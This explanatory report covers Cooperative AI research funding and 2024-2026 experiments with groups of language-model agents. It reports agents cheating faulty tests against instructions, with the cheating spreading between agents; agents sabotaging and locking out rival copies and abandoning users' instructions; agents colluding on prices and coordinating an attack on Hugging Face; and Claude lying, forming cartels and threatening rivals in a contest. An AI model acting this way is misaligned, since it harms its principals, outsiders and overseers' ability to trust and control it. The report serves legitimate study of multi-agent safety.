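| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How training might produce goals such as spite |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | Measuring AI systems' ability to coerce |
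| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | Helping humanitarian negotiators |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | Risks to peace from interacting agents |

Three of the newer grants bear directly on objections to the field. Hatz's project could provide a way to tell when a dual-use skill is growing, which is half of what differential progress requires. Taylor asks whether a model trained on data containing more spiteful behaviour is more likely to become spiteful in later reinforcement learning. Doshi-Velez's group is building software that extracts key facts from negotiators' case files and suggests coalitions, and plans to test it with frontline negotiators. This is the kind of help for human cooperation that Shah found most promising.

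Procaccia's grant concerns how one AI system should serve several people who disagree, a problem the founders left open when they took preferences as given. His method infers what each person wants from their behaviour and combines the results. One way to combine them is to multiply people's utilities rather than add them, which avoids having to decide whose preferences are stronger. If policy A is worth 3 to one person and 1 to another, and policy B is worth 2 and 3, then B has both the higher sum, 5 against 4, and the higher product, 6 against 3. If the first person's utility is instead measured in units a tenth the size, A is worth 30 and 1, and B is worth 20 and 3. Nobody's preferences have changed, but A now has the higher sum, 31 against 23, while B still has the higher product, 60 against 30.

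The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, helped start Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The foundation's donor gave the lab another $3 million directly, according to the foundation's *Announcements* page.

In the talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer illustrated the laboratory's concerns with two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One seller's software set its price at just over 0.99 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about a quarter, and the price reached about $24 million before someone stopped it. At that rate, a $35 book would reach $24 million in fewer than 60 rounds.

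Conitzer also argued that two AI agents can each be almost perfectly aligned with the same human goal and still produce the worst possible result. In a version of a puzzle called the traveller's dilemma, two agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and their owner's benefit equals the lower number. Each agent's score is the owner's benefit, plus 2 points if its own number is the lower one or minus 2 if it is the higher. If both choose 100, each scores 100, but either could score 101 by switching to 99. The other agent then does best by choosing 98, and the same reasoning continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, and the owner gets nothing. The small flaw in each agent's alignment becomes a large problem only because the two agents interact.

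The laboratory studies ways to achieve cooperation that people could not use. For example, if two programs can read each other's source code, each can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither gains by changing its code, because the other would then defect. Conitzer called this kind of result very theoretical and probably very brittle, and his colleague Caspar Oesterheld has worked on making it robust in learning systems.

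The Oxford grant paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt, the first postdoctoral researcher in Foerster's new group, which studies agents that take into account that other agents are also learning. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent could teach its partner to cooperate by consistently rewarding cooperation. Khan's smaller grant funded tests of these methods, known as opponent shaping, in more complex games. Opponent shaping is dual-use, because an agent that can teach its partner to cooperate may also be able to teach it to accept a bad deal.

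In 2023, the foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a contest at NeurIPS using Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's set of simulated worlds for testing groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The contest offered $10,000 in prizes and received 672 submissions from 117 teams. Contestants trained agents for mixed-motive games that required coordination, bargaining, and the enforcement of commitments. The organisers then tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in situations the contestants had not foreseen, because an agent that cooperates only with copies of itself would be of little use.

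The organisers ranked entries by the submitted agents' average reward, which is an imperfect measure of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, an agent that betrays a cooperative partner raises its own reward but halves the pair's total. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues reported the results in *Melting Pot Contest* in 2024. In the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, they compared the rewards of the top 12 teams' agents with those of their partners in each game, and saw further reason to use other measures as well. The contest drew researchers to the problem, but its ranking alone cannot identify the best cooperators. The foundation ran a second contest in 2024, for language-model agents.

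The foundation planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. Its open call drew more than 350 applications over four deadlines. It funded three, for £657,000, and asked two other applicants for revisions. Its grants that year totaled only £1.03 million, including PhD fellowships, and it ended the year with £2.7 million in reserves, so money was evidently not the main constraint. In response, the foundation described its scope more precisely, asked for full proposals only from the best applicants, and opened an early-career track for projects of up to £100,000 and 12 months. Hatz received the first grant on that track.

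### The PhD Fellowship and other training

The first fellowship round, in 2024, offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition where needed. The foundation topped up existing stipends, so a student who already had $25,000 would get $15,000. It chose 16 fellows for 2025, eight with full funding and eight "affiliates" who received other benefits.

The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 PhD fellows for 2026 from 240 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). All receive budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, but only the top-ranked "Scholars" receive living support, of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. The foundation placed the Scholars in the top 1% of applicants, which taken literally means two or three people. The 2027 round is open until 20 December 2026. The summary of the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD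 Fellowship* lists computing, conference and wellbeing budgets and a community of researchers, but does not mention living support.

The first cohort's research topics include how agents can learn cooperative skills from recorded data, how to detect deception, and how AI could support public deliberation. The second cohort focuses more on collusion. One fellow will look for the circuits inside models that let them coordinate covertly, and another will plant decoy agents in a simulated research team to see whether the other agents try to conspire with them. These projects address what Dafoe considered one of the programme's biggest downsides. A third fellow thinks that aligning AI with humanity is less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else.

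The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) lists 177 applications for the first cohort, while the accounts list 150. Interest grew by either count, but the number of applications also depends on publicity, the money on offer, and how long the form takes to fill in. It is a poor guide to quality, since the foundation found only 30% of the first round's applications both relevant and good.

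It also cannot show whether the research would have happened anyway. Many fellows were already doctoral students in the field when they won their places. Nine of the 30 had supervisors who have also received foundation grants, and one was a research engineer at the foundation. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and outside experts helped to assess the first cohort's applications. Still, some fellows would probably have done similar work without the fellowship, especially those who receive no living support. The foundation could learn more by comparing the fellows' later research with that of applicants who narrowly missed out.

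The foundation also supports shorter courses:

- AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town for ten researchers, which ended in April 2026.
- The annual summer school grew from 46 participants in 2024 to over 65 in 2025, and moved to Canada in 2026.
- An eight-week online course ran in July and August 2026.

At the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees reported feeling more motivated to work in the field. That is encouraging, but they had already chosen to attend, and motivation at the end of a course may not last.

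In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) acknowledged that it was too early to draw conclusions about the grants' long-term effects. Tilli runs the foundation's grants programme, and no outside evaluation appears to have been published. The auditors checked the accounts but did not assess whether the research was worth the money.

### The joint call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the offer. The $10 million is roughly three times the value of the twelve grants on the 2024 list.

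Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or for $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one to two years. Companies could take part but not lead. In Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company named four priorities:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces
- the science of how abilities and failures emerge in networks of agents
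- secure systems for agents' identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents

The call is mainly about agents that work for different principals, and so about horizontal coordination. In their 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues wanted to build cooperative skills, whereas most of the call's priorities concern predicting and containing what groups of agents do. Someone who worries that better cooperators will also collude better could support these priorities without accepting the hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial.

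According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers for the call also consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This test is narrower than neglectedness, because a project could pass it even if a university or another charity would have funded the work.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026. The foundation had announced no awards on its blog by 9 September.

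## What experiments with AI agents show, 2024 to 2026

The agents in the Melting Pot contest had learned a few games by trial and error and could do nothing else. An agent built on a large language model can read the rules of a new game, bargain over it in English, and then write software. This versatility drew many Cooperative AI researchers to language-model agents and made the agents useful outside the laboratory. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's Claude Research runs several copies of the model Claude at once, and the company's programming tool, Claude Code, hands parts of a job to further copies. With language-model agents, researchers could test some of the claims that the field's founders and critics had only been able to argue about.

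### Three ways for a group to fail

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), divided the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. The term covers overfishing as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price fixing.

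"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025) predicts that miscoordination will become rarer as AI systems improve, because agents that communicate well can usually agree on a plan. Conflict and collusion might get worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the result that people want. The report also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures.

| Risk factor | Example |
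|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Trading agents learn to manipulate a financial market |
| Network effects | A falsehood spreads as agents pass information along |
| Selection pressures | Competition favours agents with undesirable dispositions |
| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs react to one another, as in the 2010 "flash crash" |
| Commitment and trust | An automatic system of retaliation carries out a threat by mistake |
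| Emergent agency | Several models, each safe alone, together get around a safeguard |
| Multi-agent security | An agent attacks its overseer although nobody asked it to |

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each model drove correctly by its own rules. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, so the result shows that such failures can happen but not how often they will.

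### Cooperation and capability

In 2021 Dafoe and his co-authors predicted that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Piatti, Jin and colleagues ran an early test of this prediction in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), using a simulation they built called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. The agents succeed if the fish last 12 months.

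If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If one agent catches 20 instead, only 40 tons remain, and they grow to 80. To restore the lake to 100 tons the following month, the group must leave 50, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the agent that overfished gets 26 tons instead of 20, each of the others gets 16 instead of 20, and the group's total catch falls by 10. If all five agents catch 20 tons, they empty the lake in the first month.

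Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs. GPT-4 did so in 6.7%, and small models such as Llama-3-8B never got past the first month. The researchers attributed most failures to poor foresight. Agents lasted longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. More capable models did better in this game, which counts against the 2021 prediction.

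In the 2024 Concordia contest, all 25 teams had to build their agents on Gemma 2, a small Google model, and wrote only the surrounding code, for example to manage the agent's memory. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports an average score of 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The results do not show how agents built on a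 stronger model would have done.

Foresight can also work against cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and let them put any number into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pool, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents could also join a group with sanctions, where a member could spend one token either to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one.

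Four conventional models never "free-rode", which the researchers defined as giving five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), did so 69% of the time. But reasoning does not always lead to free-riding. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, never free-rode at its medium setting, although it gave only about 11 tokens on average.

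Later models do not show a steady trend either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. These opposite trends suggest that capability alone does not determine cooperation. Affonso thinks the companies' training methods explain the difference, but the data cannot confirm that.

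The strongest models' figures are rough because each model played only one match per game against each of several fixed strategies. Even so, the models behaved differently in the last of the ten rounds, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, including Conitzer, 2026) tested which rules would get selfish agents to cooperate. The researchers told six agents to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In games played only once, the five newer agents almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often cooperated. Defecting was the best way to follow the instructions, so the defections do not show a lack of skill. The researchers then changed the rules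 and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| New partners each round, with visible records | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can decide for those who choose to use it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

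In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The agents had to propose such contracts themselves and vote on them.

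These results support Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that commitments that need everyone's consent favour cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, repetition, mediation and contracts each yielded about 99% or more of the possible gain. The newer models could use good institutions to benefit jointly, even though they defected without them.

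*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which the five agents govern themselves and can fine or expel one another. Self-government raised the whole community's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five.

### From one agent to many

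Developers mostly test their models one at a time, which is enough only if a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting jobs. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, shut down each other's work and disguised their own.

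Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. This is some evidence that more capable agents will make peace without outside help, although the Mythos models sometimes locked the others out before negotiating. The test also supports the founders' distinction between alignment and cooperation, because each agent started fighting while trying to do what its user had asked.

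Groups can also make worse decisions than one agent with the same information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a choice, such as whom to hire, and divided the evidence so that the facts all four had favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same time. In one run, agents competing for a shared computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

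In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared their earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

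Part of that gap may come from the problems, since one that tempts one agent to cheat may tempt the next. In another experiment, Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was probably high because the instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 (also 44%) cheated. A badly designed check can therefore start the cheating, which spreads when agents see others get away with it.

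An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection, but mainly when the system had not accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, compared with 82% who copied an accepted one.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, none of the agents in the networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

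Whether agents copy cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so good behaviour can carry over to groups. Vaid notes that in another team's experiments the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no developer can assume its models won't copy them.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating can also start without being planted. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 research agents, 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The method of cheating spread through a shared library of accepted work.

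### Cooperation against people's interests

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Simpler software may already do something similar. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

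Agents can also settle a dispute in ways that fail their principals. In several of the conflicts over programming languages, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave way. This ended the conflict, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions, sacrificing vertical coordination for horizontal coordination. One agent had also looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language, a small example of how bargaining skill can serve manipulation as well as fairness.

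In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked independently coordinated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anderson argues that developers face a difficult trade-off, because agents that learn to work under a coordinating agent may also defer to a group that is misbehaving. OpenAI thinks such training contributed to its agents' deference.

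Agents that learn to compete may resort to threats and fraud. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. This supports the founders' worry that agents trained in contests would also learn to fight, but it shows that a developer can sometimes find and remove the cause.

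### What counts as cooperation

Anthropic's price-fixing agents would do well on many tests of cooperation. Piatti and colleagues measured how long a resource lasted, Affonso how often a model chose the cooperative move, and Tewolde and colleagues how much of the joint gain the players achieved. These games involve only the players, so none of the measures includes harm to outsiders. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, point out that researchers use "cooperation" for anything from sharing information to having identical goals, and often treat it as a synonym for "coordination". People may then credit agents with good morals when the agents are only maximising a shared score.

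Small changes to an experiment can also reverse its result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds. It almost never cooperated when Tewolde and colleagues had it play single-round games and told it to maximise its own points. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma 87% of the time when it was shown no earlier rounds, and 25% when it was shown 80. Three other models stayed at or near 100% however many rounds they were shown. A model's cooperation rate therefore means little without a description of its instructions, memory and partners.

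Most of these experiments also lack real rivals. Models from different companies played each other in the experiments by Affonso and by Tewolde and colleagues, but only for points. Anthropic used copies of one model in each conflict over programming languages, and one team wrote all the instructions. Rival companies or governments would keep secrets, choose different models, and change their agents after losing money. Copies of one model may find it easier to reach a truce because they reason alike, but they are also more likely to make the same mistake at once. Experiments with copies could therefore make conflict between rivals' agents look rarer or more common than it would be.
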